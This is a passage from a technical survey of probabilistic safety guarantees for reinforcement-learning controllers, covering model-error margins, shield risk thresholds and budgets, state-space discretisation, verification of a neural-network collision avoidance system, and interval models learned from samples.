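
The coupling bound gives a simple rule for a requirement with a horizon:

$$\hat F_H(\pi)\le p-H\varepsilon\quad\Longrightarrow\quad F_H(\pi)\le p.$$

To guarantee a failure probability of at most p in the true system, the engineer checks the model against the stricter threshold p − Hε. If the requirement is a success probability of at least λ, the threshold for the model is λ + Hε.

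Suppose a robot crashes with probability 0.001 at each step in the model and 0.002 in the true system, and that it runs for 50 steps. The model's failure probability is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or 4.9 percent, and the true one is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰, or 9.5 percent. The error per step is 0.001, so Hε is 5 percent. An engineer who checks the model against a threshold of 5 percent will accept this robot, but the check guarantees only that the true failure probability is at most 10 percent.

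Guaranteeing a risk of at most 5 percent would require a threshold of 5 − 5 = 0 percent on the model, which this robot cannot meet. The engineer could improve the model alone, but for a robot with a computed risk of 4.9 percent, ε would have to fall to about 0.000024. Improving the model and the policy together is easier. If ε is 0.0005, the threshold on the model is 2.5 percent, and a policy with a computed risk of 0.0005 per step meets it with a total risk just under 2.5 percent.

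The ε in the rule has to cover every source of error in the transition probabilities. Total variation distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the engineer can bound each source separately and add the bounds. If discretising the state space contributes at most 0.0002 per step and estimating probabilities from data at most 0.0003, then ε is 0.0005. If the bound on the estimation error holds with 95 percent confidence, so does the guarantee. The sum also has to include any difference between the checked policy and the deployed one. If the two choose different actions with probability at most 0.0001 in each state, ε grows by 0.0001. Numerical error in the solver affects only the final figure, so the engineer subtracts it once rather than H times.

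A missing transition counts like any other error. If the model omits a 0.02 chance of crashing, the distance at that state and action is at least 0.02. The rule therefore still works when the transition graph is incomplete, as long as the total probability of the missing transitions is bounded. Like the containment proof, it does not cover a missing state variable such as the brake temperature.

When Hε reaches p, the stricter threshold is zero, and beyond that point the rule rejects every policy. For a risk threshold of 5 percent, this happens quickly:

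| Error per step, ε | Horizon at which Hε reaches 5 percent | Duration at ten steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 steps | 0.5 seconds |
| 0.001 | 50 steps | 5 seconds |
| 0.0001 | 500 steps | 50 seconds |
| 0.00001 | 5,000 steps | 8 minutes 20 seconds |

At ε = 0.001, the exponential bound extends the longest usable horizon by just one step, from 50 to 51, because the two bounds are almost equal when both are small. They differ noticeably only when the possible error is larger than most designers would accept.

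A system can be safe even when its threshold is zero, because the rule assumes that all misplaced probability leads to failure. A robot that takes an unexpected detour, for example, may still arrive safely. In the interval example, with a distance of 0.05, the rule adds 0.05 to the computed failure probability of 0.028, for a total of 0.078. The worst case over the intervals was only 0.042, because they limited the crash probability to 0.03. Intervals keep information about where the misplaced probability can go, which a single distance discards.

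The engineer can recover part of the loss by running robust value iteration on an uncertainty set containing all distributions within distance ε of the estimate. For the robot with 50 steps, the worst case raises the crash probability to 0.002 at each step, which gives 9.5 percent overall, compared with 9.9 percent from the margin. The gain is larger when the dangerous states are hard to reach. However, the margin requires only an ordinary model checker, and one number covers every policy.

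### Requirements without a horizon

Many safety requirements have no horizon; for example, a robot should never crash, however long it runs. The margin Hε is then unbounded, and the rule itself fails, not just the proof of it.

Suppose a parking position is safe forever in the model, but a robot parked there actually rolls into traffic with probability one in a million per step. The failure probability in the model is 0. The true failure probability is 0.1 percent after a thousand steps, 63 percent after a million steps (about 28 hours at ten steps per second), and 99 percent after five million. In the limit it is 1. A smaller per-step probability slows this growth but doesn't change the limit unless it is zero, so reducing ε solves the problem only if ε becomes exactly zero.

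Kearns and Singh use a similar two-state process to show that guarantees over a finite time must account for slow transitions. Their process moves to the second state with a small probability Δ per step, so an agent needs on the order of 1/Δ steps to learn that state's value. In their example, the rare transition leads to a high reward. If it led to a failure instead, the system could operate normally for a long time before a failure that was certain to happen eventually.

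Discounting gives a finite error bound, but it changes the requirement. With γ = 0.99, rewards after about 920 steps contribute less than 0.01 to the value, according to a formula from Kearns and Singh. If a crash carries a penalty of 1, the expected discounted penalty for parking is only about 0.0001, even though the robot is certain to roll into traffic eventually.

Two kinds of knowledge make an unlimited requirement manageable. The first is knowing that every run ends soon. The copies in the coupling argument can then separate only before the end, so the error is at most ε times the expected number of steps in the model. This bound applies in the corridor because the run ends at the goal. A robot that always goes slowly takes two steps on average. Suppose its true crash probability per step is 0.03 instead of the model's 0.02, and the extra 0.01 is taken from the probability of reaching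 the goal. Then ε is 0.01 and the bound on the error is 0.02. The true failure probability is 0.06 and the model's is 0.04, so the error equals the bound.

Alternatively, the engineer may know that a transition is impossible, for example because a mechanical lock holds the parked robot. The error at that state is then zero. This knowledge must come from how the system is built, or from an assumption about it, because observing any number of steps without the transition can't rule out a sufficiently small probability that it occurs.

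RECREG makes the related assumption that if the probability of ever failing reaches the shield's threshold, the probability of failing within H* steps also reaches it. Goodall and Belardinelli give the examples of a car too close to an obstacle to stop and a submarine that has failed to resurface, both of which will fail within a limited time. They suggest that an engineer who does not know H* can increase its value until the agent is as safe as desired.

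For the parking position and a threshold of 0.0001, H* must be at least 101 steps, so the total variation distance must be below 0.0001/101, which is less than one in a million. The assumption can therefore hold despite the leak, but only with an H* so large that the model has to be accurate enough to reveal the leak. Adjusting H* by experiment would probably not help, since 100 test runs of 100 steps in the parking position would have only a 1 percent chance of producing a failure.

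### Risk at each step and risk over a run

The risks that a shield permits accumulate in the same way as model errors. The fresh risk of an action is the amount by which it raises the failure probability above that of the safest way to continue. A shield that allows a fresh risk of 0.0001 at each step can allow a failure probability of 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 1 percent, over 100 steps, and about 63 percent over 10,000 steps. If the model also underestimates the risk by 0.0001 at each step, the figure for 100 steps doubles to about 2 percent.

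Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) point out in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the shield by Jansen and colleagues has no formal guarantee for the resulting policy and may violate the safety requirement in practice. RECREG and the shield by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues both aim for a bound that covers the whole run, but they use different methods.

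### Thresholds that add up to p

RECREG trains a task policy to collect reward and a backup policy to avoid failure. At step t, the task policy proposes an action, and the shield computes the probability of failure if the robot performs that action and the backup policy acts from then on. If this probability is below a threshold p_t, the robot performs the proposed action. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action. The thresholds p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on must add up to at most p.

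In a run of T steps, the designer can set every threshold to p/T. With p = 0.01 and T = 100, each threshold is 0.0001. For an unlimited run, the thresholds have to shrink, and Goodall and Belardinelli suggest making them inversely proportional to the square of the step number. With the same p, the threshold is 0.0061 at the first step, 0.00006 at the tenth and 0.0000006 at the hundredth.

Their first theorem states that the shielded agent fails with probability at most p if the thresholds add up to at most p and the backup policy's own failure probability at the start is below p. The proof adds up the risks of the actions that the shield approves but omits the risk incurred while the backup policy is acting.

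Suppose that every first move has a crash probability of 0.0099, and that the robot can then continue without risk. With p = 0.01 and 100 thresholds of 0.0001, the shield rejects the task policy's first action, and the backup policy takes an equally risky one. The task policy may then take 99 shortcuts, each with a risk just below 0.0001. The total failure probability is close to 2 percent, although both conditions of the theorem hold.

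The guarantee holds again if the thresholds p_t add up to p minus the starting risk. The backup policy's failure probability from the robot's current state stays the same on average while the backup policy acts, and each action that the shield approves raises its average by at most p_t. The overall probability of failure is therefore at most the starting risk plus the sum of the thresholds, which is p. In the example, the thresholds for all the shortcuts together would add up to 0.0001.

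Even with this change, fixed thresholds forbid some actions that a safe agent could take, because risk allowed at one step but not used cannot be carried over to later steps. Suppose that a run of 100 steps offers a single shortcut, at step 60, with a risk of 0.5 percent. An agent that takes it and otherwise runs no risk stays within a threshold of 1 percent for the whole run, but the shield blocks the shortcut because its risk exceeds the 0.01 percent allowed at each step. The designer could set a larger threshold for step 60, but only if they knew in advance when the shortcut would appear.

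Unavoidable risk also makes the shield more restrictive. If the robot must cross a road at step 80 with a risk of 0.5 percent, every action before then has a failure probability of at least 0.5 percent. The shield rejects all of them, including harmless ones, and the backup policy controls the robot for the first 80 steps. Comparing p_t with only the new risk each action adds would avoid this, and the bound would still hold by the same argument about averages.

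Very small thresholds also make the check difficult. If the shield estimates failure probabilities from simulated runs, the formula in RECREG requires about three billion runs per decision for a margin of 0.00005 with 95 percent confidence. Exact model checking does not need these runs.

Goodall and Belardinelli consider an equal division of p too cautious for most purposes. They say that in practice a shield can keep a running total, subtracting the immediate risk of each action and adjusting the remainder for the robot's survival. They do not subtract later risk, because the shield would otherwise count it twice. As described, however, the running total does not guarantee that the failure probability of the whole run stays within p. Suppose an action sends the robot onto an icy slope with probability 0.01, and a robot on the slope later crashes with probability 0.9. The action's failure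 probability is 0.009, so a shield with a threshold of 0.01 allows it, and the shield subtracts nothing because the immediate risk is zero. A robot that misses the slope still has the full 0.01 and may try again. After ten attempts, its failure probability is almost 9 percent.

### Carrying a violation budget

The shield in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* closes this gap by making the agent account for the slope in advance. Each state has a safety level, which starts at p and works like the violation budget in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. When the agent chooses an action, it also chooses a level for every possible next state. The average of these levels may not exceed the current level, and none may fall below β, the upper bound on the lowest achievable failure probability.

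On a slope with an unavoidable crash probability of 0.9, the level must be at least 0.9. This uses up 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 of the original 0.01, leaving 0.001. The robot misses the slope with probability 0.99, so the level in that case can be at most 0.001 / 0.99, or about 0.00101. A second attempt would need 0.009, so the shield blocks it. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every memoryless policy on the enlarged state space fails with probability at most p. In the original state space, such a policy has memory because its choices depend on the level.

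Their shield requires the true transition probabilities of everything that matters for safety, while the robust shield needs only a set that contains them.

A budget can allow more than any set of thresholds with the same sum. Suppose a fair coin sends the robot left or right, each side has a shortcut with a 2 percent crash risk, and p is 1 percent. Taking the shortcut on only one side, whichever it is, has a total risk of 1 percent and is safe. RECREG forbids both shortcuts, because 2 percent exceeds p even if the designer assigns all of p to that step. With a budget, the agent can choose a level of 2 percent for one side and 0 for the other. It can also choose 1 percent for each side and take the shortcut on whichever side it reaches with probability one half.

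This example also shows why the budget shield does not contradict the impossibility proof in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. A shield that only lists permitted actions would have to permit both shortcuts, since each belongs to a safe policy. An agent that always took them would fail with probability 2 percent. The budget shield permits either plan but makes the agent choose one before the coin lands.

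*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* proves that its shield loses no reward compared with the best policy that is safe for the whole uncertainty set, provided that β is exact and any abstraction used leaves no doubt about the robot's actual history. If β is slightly too high, the possible loss depends on how far its initial value is below the threshold p. For example, if β is too high by at most 0.001 and its initial value is 0.009 below p, the lost reward is at most 2 × 0.001/(0.001 + 0.009), or 20 percent, of the largest possible total reward.

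Model error enters a similar formula. For total reward in a finite system, it contributes a fraction E/(κ + E) to the bound, where E is the error per step times the expected length of a run and κ is the slack that some policy leaves below the threshold in the worst case. The bound doubles this fraction, so when E equals κ, it no longer excludes the loss of all reward. The learned set protects the safety guarantee from this error, but a set that is too wide can push β above p at the start, and then the engineer cannot construct the shield. With long runs and an inaccurate model, the robust shield therefore has the same problem as the rule p − Hε.

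An engineer can also combine the margin with the shield for known probabilities. If the model is wrong by at most ε per step, the expected budget in the true system rises by at most ε per step. A budget that starts at p − Hε therefore guarantees a risk of at most p over H steps. RECREG loses more of the threshold to the same model error because it subtracts H*ε at every step. With p = 0.01, 100 steps, H* = 10 and ε = 0.00001, the margin is 0.0001 at each step, which adds up to the entire threshold over the run. A single margin for the run is only 0.001 and leaves 0.009 of the threshold. RECREG could also use the single margin if the model stays fixed during the run, because the task policy, the backup policy and the shield together form one policy to which the coupling bound applies.

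The extra freedom a budget gives the agent makes learning harder. If an action can lead to ten states, the agent must choose ten levels along with it. Goodall and Belardinelli compared the two shields on four tasks with known transition probabilities, and RECREG earned more reward in all four. In a grid world with coloured bombs, its average return was 26.3, against 19.0 for the budget shield. They attribute the difference to the budget shield's larger action space. RECREG's measured safety was not always higher, though. In a media-streaming task that required a safety probability of 0.96, it reached 0.951 ± 0.009, while the budget shield reached 0.990.

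## Discretising a continuous state space

Value iteration stores one number for every state, but a car's position and speed can take infinitely many values. An engineer must therefore group them into a finite number of cells or compute values only at selected points. In both cases the finite model treats different states as the same. For example, two cars travelling at the same speed, 1.1 and 1.9 metres from a wall, may share a cell although only the one farther away can stop in time. This discretisation error remains even if the engineer knows the dynamics exactly.

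### Interpolating between grid points

The simplest method places a grid of points over the state space and runs value iteration only at these points. An action rarely takes the robot exactly to a grid point, so the program interpolates, using a weighted average of the values at the surrounding points. The result is an estimate and can be too low. Suppose the grid points on a track are 1 metre apart and a hole 0.4 metres wide lies between two of them. If a robot starting at either point falls in with probability 0.02, interpolation gives 0.02 for every position in between, including the middle of the hole.

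In *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) interpolated in this way to check a lookup table for aircraft collision avoidance, but they warn that the result may not be an upper bound. *Maximizing Reach-Avoid Probabilities for Linear Stochastic Systems via Control Architectures* (2026) replaces every state in a cell with the cell's centre. A policy may then achieve a lower probability on the continuous system than the one computed on the grid, so the paper encloses the discretisation errors in a ball of fixed radius and makes the controller robust to them.

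A stricter risk threshold can compensate for interpolation only if the engineer knows how large the error can be. Suppose the failure probability changes by at most L per metre and the grid points are d metres apart. The interpolated value is then wrong by at most Ld/2, with the worst case midway between two points. Each step of value iteration interpolates again. Averaging over next states does not enlarge existing errors, so the total error after H steps is at most HLd/2. For L = 0.2 and d = 0.1, the bound is 0.01 per step and 0.5 over 50 steps. Reducing the 50-step bound to 0.025 would require grid points 5 millimetres apart.

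A function with such a limit on its slope is Lipschitz continuous, and L is its Lipschitz constant. *Monte Carlo Grid Dynamic Programming* (2023) uses Lipschitz constants to prove that the error from interpolating between randomly sampled control inputs goes to zero as the number of samples grows. Such a result justifies refining a grid, but without a value for the constant, the engineer cannot tell when the grid is fine enough. An answer that stops changing as the grid is refined can still be wrong, because a narrow hole can lie between the points of the finer grid too.

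### Margins from the smoothness of the dynamics

The constant L describes the failure probability, which is the unknown quantity. It is usually easier to start from the dynamics. If the noise is continuous, the next state x′ has a probability density t(x′ | x) that depends on the current state x. Suppose that moving x by some distance changes this density by at most h times the distance, at every x′. *FAUST²* (2014), which presents a program for turning continuous systems into finite Markov chains, then bounds the error of one step by

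$$E = h\,\delta\,V,$$

where δ is the largest diameter of a cell and V is the volume of the state space.

The formula follows from the definition of h. Two states in the same cell are at most δ apart, so their densities differ by at most hδ at any next state. Over a volume V, the probability of any event therefore differs by at most hδV between the two states. This makes E a bound on the total variation distance, so the usual margin over H steps is HE. In FAUST², the user enters the horizon and the largest acceptable error, and the program generates a Markov chain that stays within that error.

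Suppose a robot moves along a 10-metre track, and its next position is normally distributed around the intended one with a standard deviation σ of 0.5 metres. An example in *Quantitative Approximation of the Probability Distribution of a Markov Process* (2015) gives the constant for this kind of noise as h = 1/(σ²√(2πe)), which is about 0.97 here. Cells 1 centimetre wide give an error of 0.97 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.097 per step, so the margin exceeds 1 after eleven steps. If the engineer can accept a margin of at most 0.025 over 50 steps, the cells must be about 0.05 millimetres wide, and the track needs about 194,000 of them.

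The number of cells is this large mainly because of the factor V. The formula applies the largest possible difference in density to the whole track, even metres away from the robot. For two starting points 1 centimetre apart, the actual total variation distance is 0.008 rather than 0.097. Computing this distance directly allows cells 0.6 millimetres wide, which reduces the number of cells to about 16,000.

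In both versions the margin is proportional to the cell width and to the horizon, so if the horizon doubles, the width must be halved to keep the same margin. This doubles the number of cells on a track, but multiplies it by 16 in a system with four variables. *Dynamic Bayesian Networks as Formal Abstractions of Structured Stochastic Processes* (2015) derives an error bound for each dimension, which lets an engineer put the finer cells where they reduce the margin most. *Characterization and computation of infinite horizon specifications over Markov processes* (2012) shows that a bound on the error of one step does not in general extend to unlimited horizons, so narrower cells do not solve the problem there.

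The method also needs noise that spreads the next state over a continuous range. If an action always moves a robot forward by exactly 1 metre, two robots that start a millimetre apart also end up a millimetre apart. Their next-state distributions don't overlap, so the total variation distance between them is 1 at any cell width.

### The worst action and the worst next cell

A sound abstraction builds the discretisation error into the model. Gracia and Lahijanian (2025), in *Beyond Interval MDPs*, note that this usually gives more accurate guarantees than computing the error separately and adding it to the result as a margin.

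Katz and colleagues use a version that works for a fixed neural-network policy and for actions with finitely many possible outcomes. For each cell c, a verification program finds the set A_c of all actions that the network could choose somewhere in the cell. Outcome i of an action has probability p_i and can take the points of c to several different cells, which form the set C_i(c, a). The bound on the failure probability is 1 for every cell that overlaps the unsafe region, and for the others

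$$\overline F(c)=\max_{a\in A_c}\ \sum_i p_i\ \max_{c'\in C_i(c,a)}\overline F(c').$$

The equation resembles the robust Bellman equation, except that the agent's action is now also a worst case.

The bound is valid by induction on the number of steps. Suppose the values are upper bounds on the true probability of failing within k steps from every point of every cell. From a point x in c, the network's action a is in A_c, and outcome i takes x to a point in one of the cells in C_i(c, a). The failure probability from there is at most the largest value among these cells. Averaging over the outcomes and taking the worst action therefore gives a bound for k + 1 steps. The argument holds for cells of any width, so a coarse partition also gives a valid bound, though it may be too loose to be useful.

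The two maxima correspond to two sources of overestimation. Policy error arises when the network chooses a dangerous action in one corner of a cell and the model allows it everywhere in the cell. Worst-case transition error arises when an outcome can lead to several cells and the model always uses the most dangerous one. Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a slippery world in which an agent must walk around a pit, moving in the chosen direction with probability 0.7 and in each of the other three directions with probability 0.1. In their diagram, one outcome can lead to cells with failure probabilities between 0.03 and 0.13, and the model uses 0.13 for every starting point.

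### A collision avoidance network

The main application is a set of neural networks that advise a pilot to climb, descend or carry on. They are loosely based on ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems that rely on a large lookup table. The networks receive the relative altitude of the other aircraft, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, and the time until the two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally. If they are also within 100 feet vertically at that point, the encounter counts as a near mid-air collision. There are nine possible advisories, with a separate network for each previous advisory. Each step lasts one second, so an encounter that begins 40 seconds before the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally has a horizon of 40 steps.

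The assumed dynamics are deliberately unfavourable. The aircraft responds to the previous advisory rather than the current one, and after a climb or descend advisory it accelerates in the wrong direction 20 percent of the time. The other aircraft has one of three vertical accelerations with equal probability.

To limit policy error, the program starts with a single cell and splits any cell in which the network can choose more than one action, down to a minimum size. It first evaluates the network at the cell's corners, and if two corners give different actions, it splits the cell without running the slower verification step. This process took 11 minutes for the full problem, compared with an estimated 4.4 hours for a uniform grid at the minimum size. During value iteration, the program then limits transition error by splitting any cell where the values of the next cells for one outcome differ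 by more than a threshold.

Katz and colleagues measured the effect on a simplified problem in which the other aircraft descends at 90 feet per second:

| Cells split | Number of cells | Model-checking time | Bound on collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only where the action varies | 0.34 million | 157 s | 1.0 |
| Also where next-cell values differ by over 0.5 | 0.69 million | 218 s | 1.0 |
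| Same, with a threshold of 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 s | 0.372 |
| Same, with a threshold of 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 s | 0.0305 |
| Also where the risks of possible actions differ by over 0.005 | 12 million | 6,336 s | 0.0268 |

Every row uses the same networks and dynamics and gives a valid upper bound, so the true maximum is at most 0.0268 and any excess over this in the other rows is overestimation. With a risk threshold of 5 percent, the networks would fail under the first three partitions and pass under the last two. Almost all the improvement came from reducing the transition error. The final partition quadrupled the running time for a small gain, perhaps because the initial splitting had already removed most of the policy error. A uniform partition at the minimum cell size would have needed 236 million cells.

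For the full problem, the bound was 0.0605 after about ten days on nine processor cores. In the worst cell, both aircraft are descending fast and the intruder is about 660 feet below. When both begin in level flight, the bound is 0.0473. Katz and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations from various starting points, and the estimated probabilities were close to the bounds but never above them. The 6 percent bound may seem high for aviation because it applies only to aircraft already on course to lose horizontal separation and includes the pessimistic model of the pilot's response. Early on, the analysis also exposed an error in the software that generated the policy.

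### Following the controller from its starting states

Katz and colleagues partition the whole state space, but *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) models only the regions that a controller can reach from given starting states. Its algorithm, MOSAIC, uses abstract interpretation, which computes with sets instead of single values. Each state of the finite model is a box, such as a range of angles and a range of speeds for a pendulum. Interval arithmetic turns each box into another box that contains every possible next state.

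The program must first determine which actions the network chooses inside a box. It adds an output layer whose value is negative where the network chooses a given action and positive elsewhere, and computes upper and lower bounds on this value over the box. If the upper bound is negative, the network chooses the action everywhere in the box, and if the lower bound is positive, it never does. Otherwise the program halves the box along its longest side and repeats the test on each half. The resulting pieces become choices in an MDP, and the highest failure probability over these choices is an upper bound on the true failure probability from every starting point in the box.

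The randomness in these experiments comes from faults that make the controller execute an action twice, with probability 0.2. Bacci and Parker analysed seven steps of a pendulum, which has two state variables, and of a pole balanced on a cart, which has four. The pendulum model reached about 160,000 states, or 225,000 after 50 rounds of splitting the starting regions with high bounds, and the cart model reached about 75,000. The analyses took roughly 50 minutes for the pendulum and 30 for the cart. Bacci and Parker map the bounds across the starting states instead of reporting a single figure. Splitting lowered many of the pendulum's bounds and revealed more starting regions with a bound of zero.

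A stochastic policy is harder to abstract because the probability of each action varies within a region of the state space. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) therefore computes an interval for each action probability and builds an interval MDP. An optimisation program finds the network's highest and lowest raw output for each action, and the softmax function converts these outputs into probabilities. If an interval is wider than a threshold φ, the method splits the region. An extension of PRISM then runs robust value iteration on the interval MDP. The environment itself is deterministic in these experiments.

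An action's probability is highest when its own output is at its maximum and the other actions' outputs are at their minimums, but the printed conversion formula uses 1 minus those minimums. For two actions with exact outputs of 0 and −2, the formula gives the first an upper bound of 0.05, although its probability is 0.88. This may only be a misprint, but the published bounds are sound only if the software uses the correct formula.

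A selection of the results shows how strongly the bound depends on the way the program represents and merges regions:

| System and horizon | Shape of regions | φ | Merging | Bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, 20 steps | Rectangles | 0.1 | Yes | 0.63 | 30 min |
| Bouncing ball, 20 steps | Rectangles | 0.1 | No | 0.006 | 91 min |
| Bouncing ball, 20 steps | Octagons | 0.1 | Yes | 0 | 33 min |
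| Cruise control, 7 steps | Rectangles | 0.5 | Yes | 0.62 | 29 min |
| Cruise control, 7 steps | Rectangles | 0.33 | Yes | 0.084 | 85 min |
| Cruise control, 7 steps | Rectangles | 0.33 | No | 0.040 | 176 min |
| Cruise control, 7 steps | Octagons | 0.33 | No | 0.031 | 152 min |
| Inverted pendulum, 6 steps | Rectangles | 0.5 | Yes | 0.057 | 71 min |

Merging replaces a new region with an earlier one that contains it. This keeps the model small, but the analysis then continues from every point of the larger region. In the ball game, where an agent must hit a ball often enough to keep it bouncing, merged rectangles give a failure probability of 0.63. Bacci and Parker found that some of these rectangles covered most of the states the agent visited and eventually overlapped the unsafe region. Octagons can have diagonal sides and fit the reachable states more closely. They give a failure probability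 of exactly 0, so the 0.63 is entirely overestimation.

More flexible shapes did not always help. Regions with specially chosen directions gave a bound of 0.47 for cruise control at φ = 0.33 with merging, far worse than the bounds from either shape in the table. The horizons are also short, typically the longest that the program could handle within three hours, most of which it spent building the model.

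### Removing impossible transitions

An interval MDP can contain distributions that no point in the cell can produce. Gracia and Lahijanian give an example with six neighbouring cells, s₁ to s₆. They divide the range of the noise into five parts, each with probability 1/5. From s₁, the first part leads to s₁ or s₂, the second to s₂ or s₃, and so on, with the fifth leading to s₅ or s₆.

An interval MDP records only bounds on the probability of reaching each cell. At most two parts of the noise can lead to s₂, and the same is true of s₃, so each has the interval [0, 2/5]. If these two cells are unsafe and the others are safe, the adversary can assign probability 2/5 to each and 1/5 to s₁, which gives a failure probability of 0.8. But the fourth part of the noise always leads to s₄ or s₅ and the fifth always leads to s₅ or s₆, so the true failure probability cannot exceed 0.6.

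Gracia and Lahijanian exclude such distributions by using MDPs with set-valued transitions. The model moves to a set of cells with a fixed probability, here 1/5 for each pair, and the adversary chooses only within the set. In the example, this gives the correct limit of 0.6. They prove that, for the same division of states and noise, these models are at least as accurate as interval MDPs. The models are also at least as accurate as those that add intervals for groups of cells. Solving them does not require linear programming, but the program must store which cells belong to each set.

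Katz and colleagues use an equation with the same structure, in which each outcome keeps its probability p_i and only the next cell is chosen as the worst case. Gracia and Lahijanian extend the idea to continuous noise. Interval MDPs remain in use, partly because existing tools can solve them. *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026) represents nonlinear systems as interval MDPs and points to the robust value iteration built into PRISM and Storm.

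### Simulation relations

A controller designed on the finite model must also work from every point of a cell. Badings justifies this with a probabilistic simulation relation, which links each continuous state to a state of the finite model, such as its cell. The starting states must correspond. For every state x in a cell and every action a in the finite model, there must also be a control input u that takes x to each cell with exactly the probability that the finite model gives for a.

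A robot on a track can choose how far to move, subject to random noise. In the finite model, an action could be "aim for the centre of the next cell". The robot then chooses a move of 0.3 metres if it starts 0.3 metres before that centre, and 0.8 metres if it starts 0.8 metres before it. The noise does not depend on the distance moved, so the landing position has the same distribution from every point in the cell. The transition probabilities therefore have no discretisation error, even if the cells are wide. A robot that controls only its acceleration often cannot compensate for its starting position in one step.

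Badings proves that, under such a relation, every policy of the finite model has a counterpart on the continuous system with the same probability of reaching the target safely within the horizon. The counterpart uses what he calls an interface function, which converts the action for the current cell into a suitable input for the exact state. The proof works backwards from the last step, showing at each step that every point in a cell has the same success probability as the cell. If the target and unsafe regions do not follow the cell boundaries, the finite model must use a smaller target and a larger unsafe region, and its success probability is then a lower bound on that of the continuous system.

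Exact agreement is often impossible, particularly when the probabilities come from data. Badings therefore also proves a version for robust MDPs, in which the true probabilities of reaching each cell only have to belong to the model's set of probabilities.

These theorems guarantee that the continuous system can reproduce the finite model's behaviour. They do not rule out other behaviour, so they do not cover a neural network that chooses its own inputs. A learning agent could use them by choosing among the finite model's actions and letting the interface function set the inputs. Verifying an independent network requires the opposite condition, that the finite model includes every behaviour the network could produce. The constructions of Katz and colleagues and of Bacci and Parker are designed to meet this condition.

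### Dimension, horizon and dynamics

With 100 intervals per variable, a pendulum needs 10,000 cells, a pole on a cart needs 100 million and a drone with twelve state variables needs 10²⁴. Badings points out that the number of transitions grows even faster, because each cell has several actions and each action can lead to several cells. Adaptive splitting reduces these numbers considerably when large regions are uniform, but Katz and colleagues note that the worst case is still exponential in the number of inputs. Even their corner test becomes impractical in high dimensions, because a box in n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners. They do not expect the method to work for controllers that take images as input.

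Long horizons cause a different problem, because the finite model's bound on risk can keep growing after the real risk has stopped. Suppose a robot moves away from a hazard by 0.1 metres per step, in cells 1 metre wide, and has a 0.5 percent chance of a fatal slip at each step in the first cell. It leaves this cell within ten steps, so its total risk is at most 4.9 percent. In the finite model, a robot in the first cell may still be there after the next step, and the worst case assumes that it stays every time. The bound is therefore 39 percent after 100 steps and 99 percent after 1,000. Narrower cells slow the growth of the bound but make the model larger.

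All of these bounds also depend on the assumed dynamics. Katz and colleagues state that their guarantee holds for their model of the two aircraft. If only the probabilities of the accelerations are wrong, by a total variation distance of at most 0.001 per step, the usual margin for 40 steps raises the bound from 0.0605 to about 0.10. If the accelerations themselves are slightly wrong, the assumed and true next states may not overlap, which makes the margin useless. The engineer can instead enlarge each outcome's region of possible next states by the largest possible deviation. The induction still works because it only requires these regions to contain every true next state. Both corrections require a limit on how wrong the dynamics can be, which has to come from physical knowledge or measurements.

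## Learning the transition model from samples

A bound on model error estimated from samples is uncertain, because an unlucky sample can make a dangerous action look safe. The standard method is to try each action many times, count the outcomes and compute an interval for every transition probability. This gives an interval MDP that contains the true probabilities with confidence 1 − δ, where δ is the largest acceptable chance that at least one interval misses the true probability.

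### From counts to an interval MDP

Suppose the engineer tries the slow action in the corridor 1,000 times. The robot stays where it is 500 times, reaches the goal 480 times and crashes 20 times. For an outcome that occurs k times in n independent trials, Hoeffding's inequality gives the interval

$$\left[\frac{k}{n}-c,\ \frac{k}{n}+c\right],\qquad c=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\tau)}{2n}},$$

which contains the true probability with confidence 1 − τ. The engineer cuts off any part below 0 or above 1.

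The corridor has five transitions, three for the slow action and two for the fast one, and all five intervals must be right together. By the union bound, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most the sum of the individual chances, so an overall δ of 0.05 gives each interval τ = 0.01. The margin c is then 0.051, and the crash probability of the slow action lies between 0 and 0.071. For a robot that always goes slowly, the worst-case failure probability over these intervals is 0.14, compared with 0.04 under the observed frequencies.

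Hoeffding's margin is the same for every outcome, but the frequency of a rare event varies less between samples than that of an event with probability one half. The Clopper–Pearson interval accounts for this. Its upper end is the probability at which k or fewer occurrences would have a chance of only τ/2, and its lower end is the probability at which k or more would have that same chance. For the 20 crashes, the interval is 0.010 to 0.034, and the worst-case failure probability falls to 0.073. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses these intervals for its learned models. With ψ transitions, the resulting set of models contains the true model with probability at least 1 − ψτ.

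The number of samples needed per action grows only logarithmically with the number of transitions, τ. With 10,000 transitions instead of five, the engineer needs about 2.4 times as many samples of each action for the same Hoeffding margin.

*What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) describes several ways to divide δ more efficiently. If an action has only two outcomes, the interval for one determines the interval for the other. Samples of different actions are independent, which permits a slightly larger τ than the union bound, but with 1,000 actions and δ = 0.05 the gain is under 3 percent. Some transitions need no interval. If the agent can move around a group of states forever and get from any of them to any other, the exact probabilities inside the group don't affect its best chance of eventually reaching a target, though they can still matter for a requirement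 with a horizon.

### Estimates without a finite-sample guarantee

A point estimate is the observed frequency without an interval. It converges to the true probability as the sample grows, but does not show how large the error is after a given number of trials. If the slow action crashes with probability 0.02 and the engineer tries it 20 times, there is a 67 percent chance of seeing no crash, in which case the estimated model gives the action a crash probability of zero.

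The Wald interval, the textbook formula that adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, has a similar weakness because it returns exactly [0, 0] when the count is zero. Meggendorfer and colleagues list it among the methods whose true confidence can fall below the stated level.

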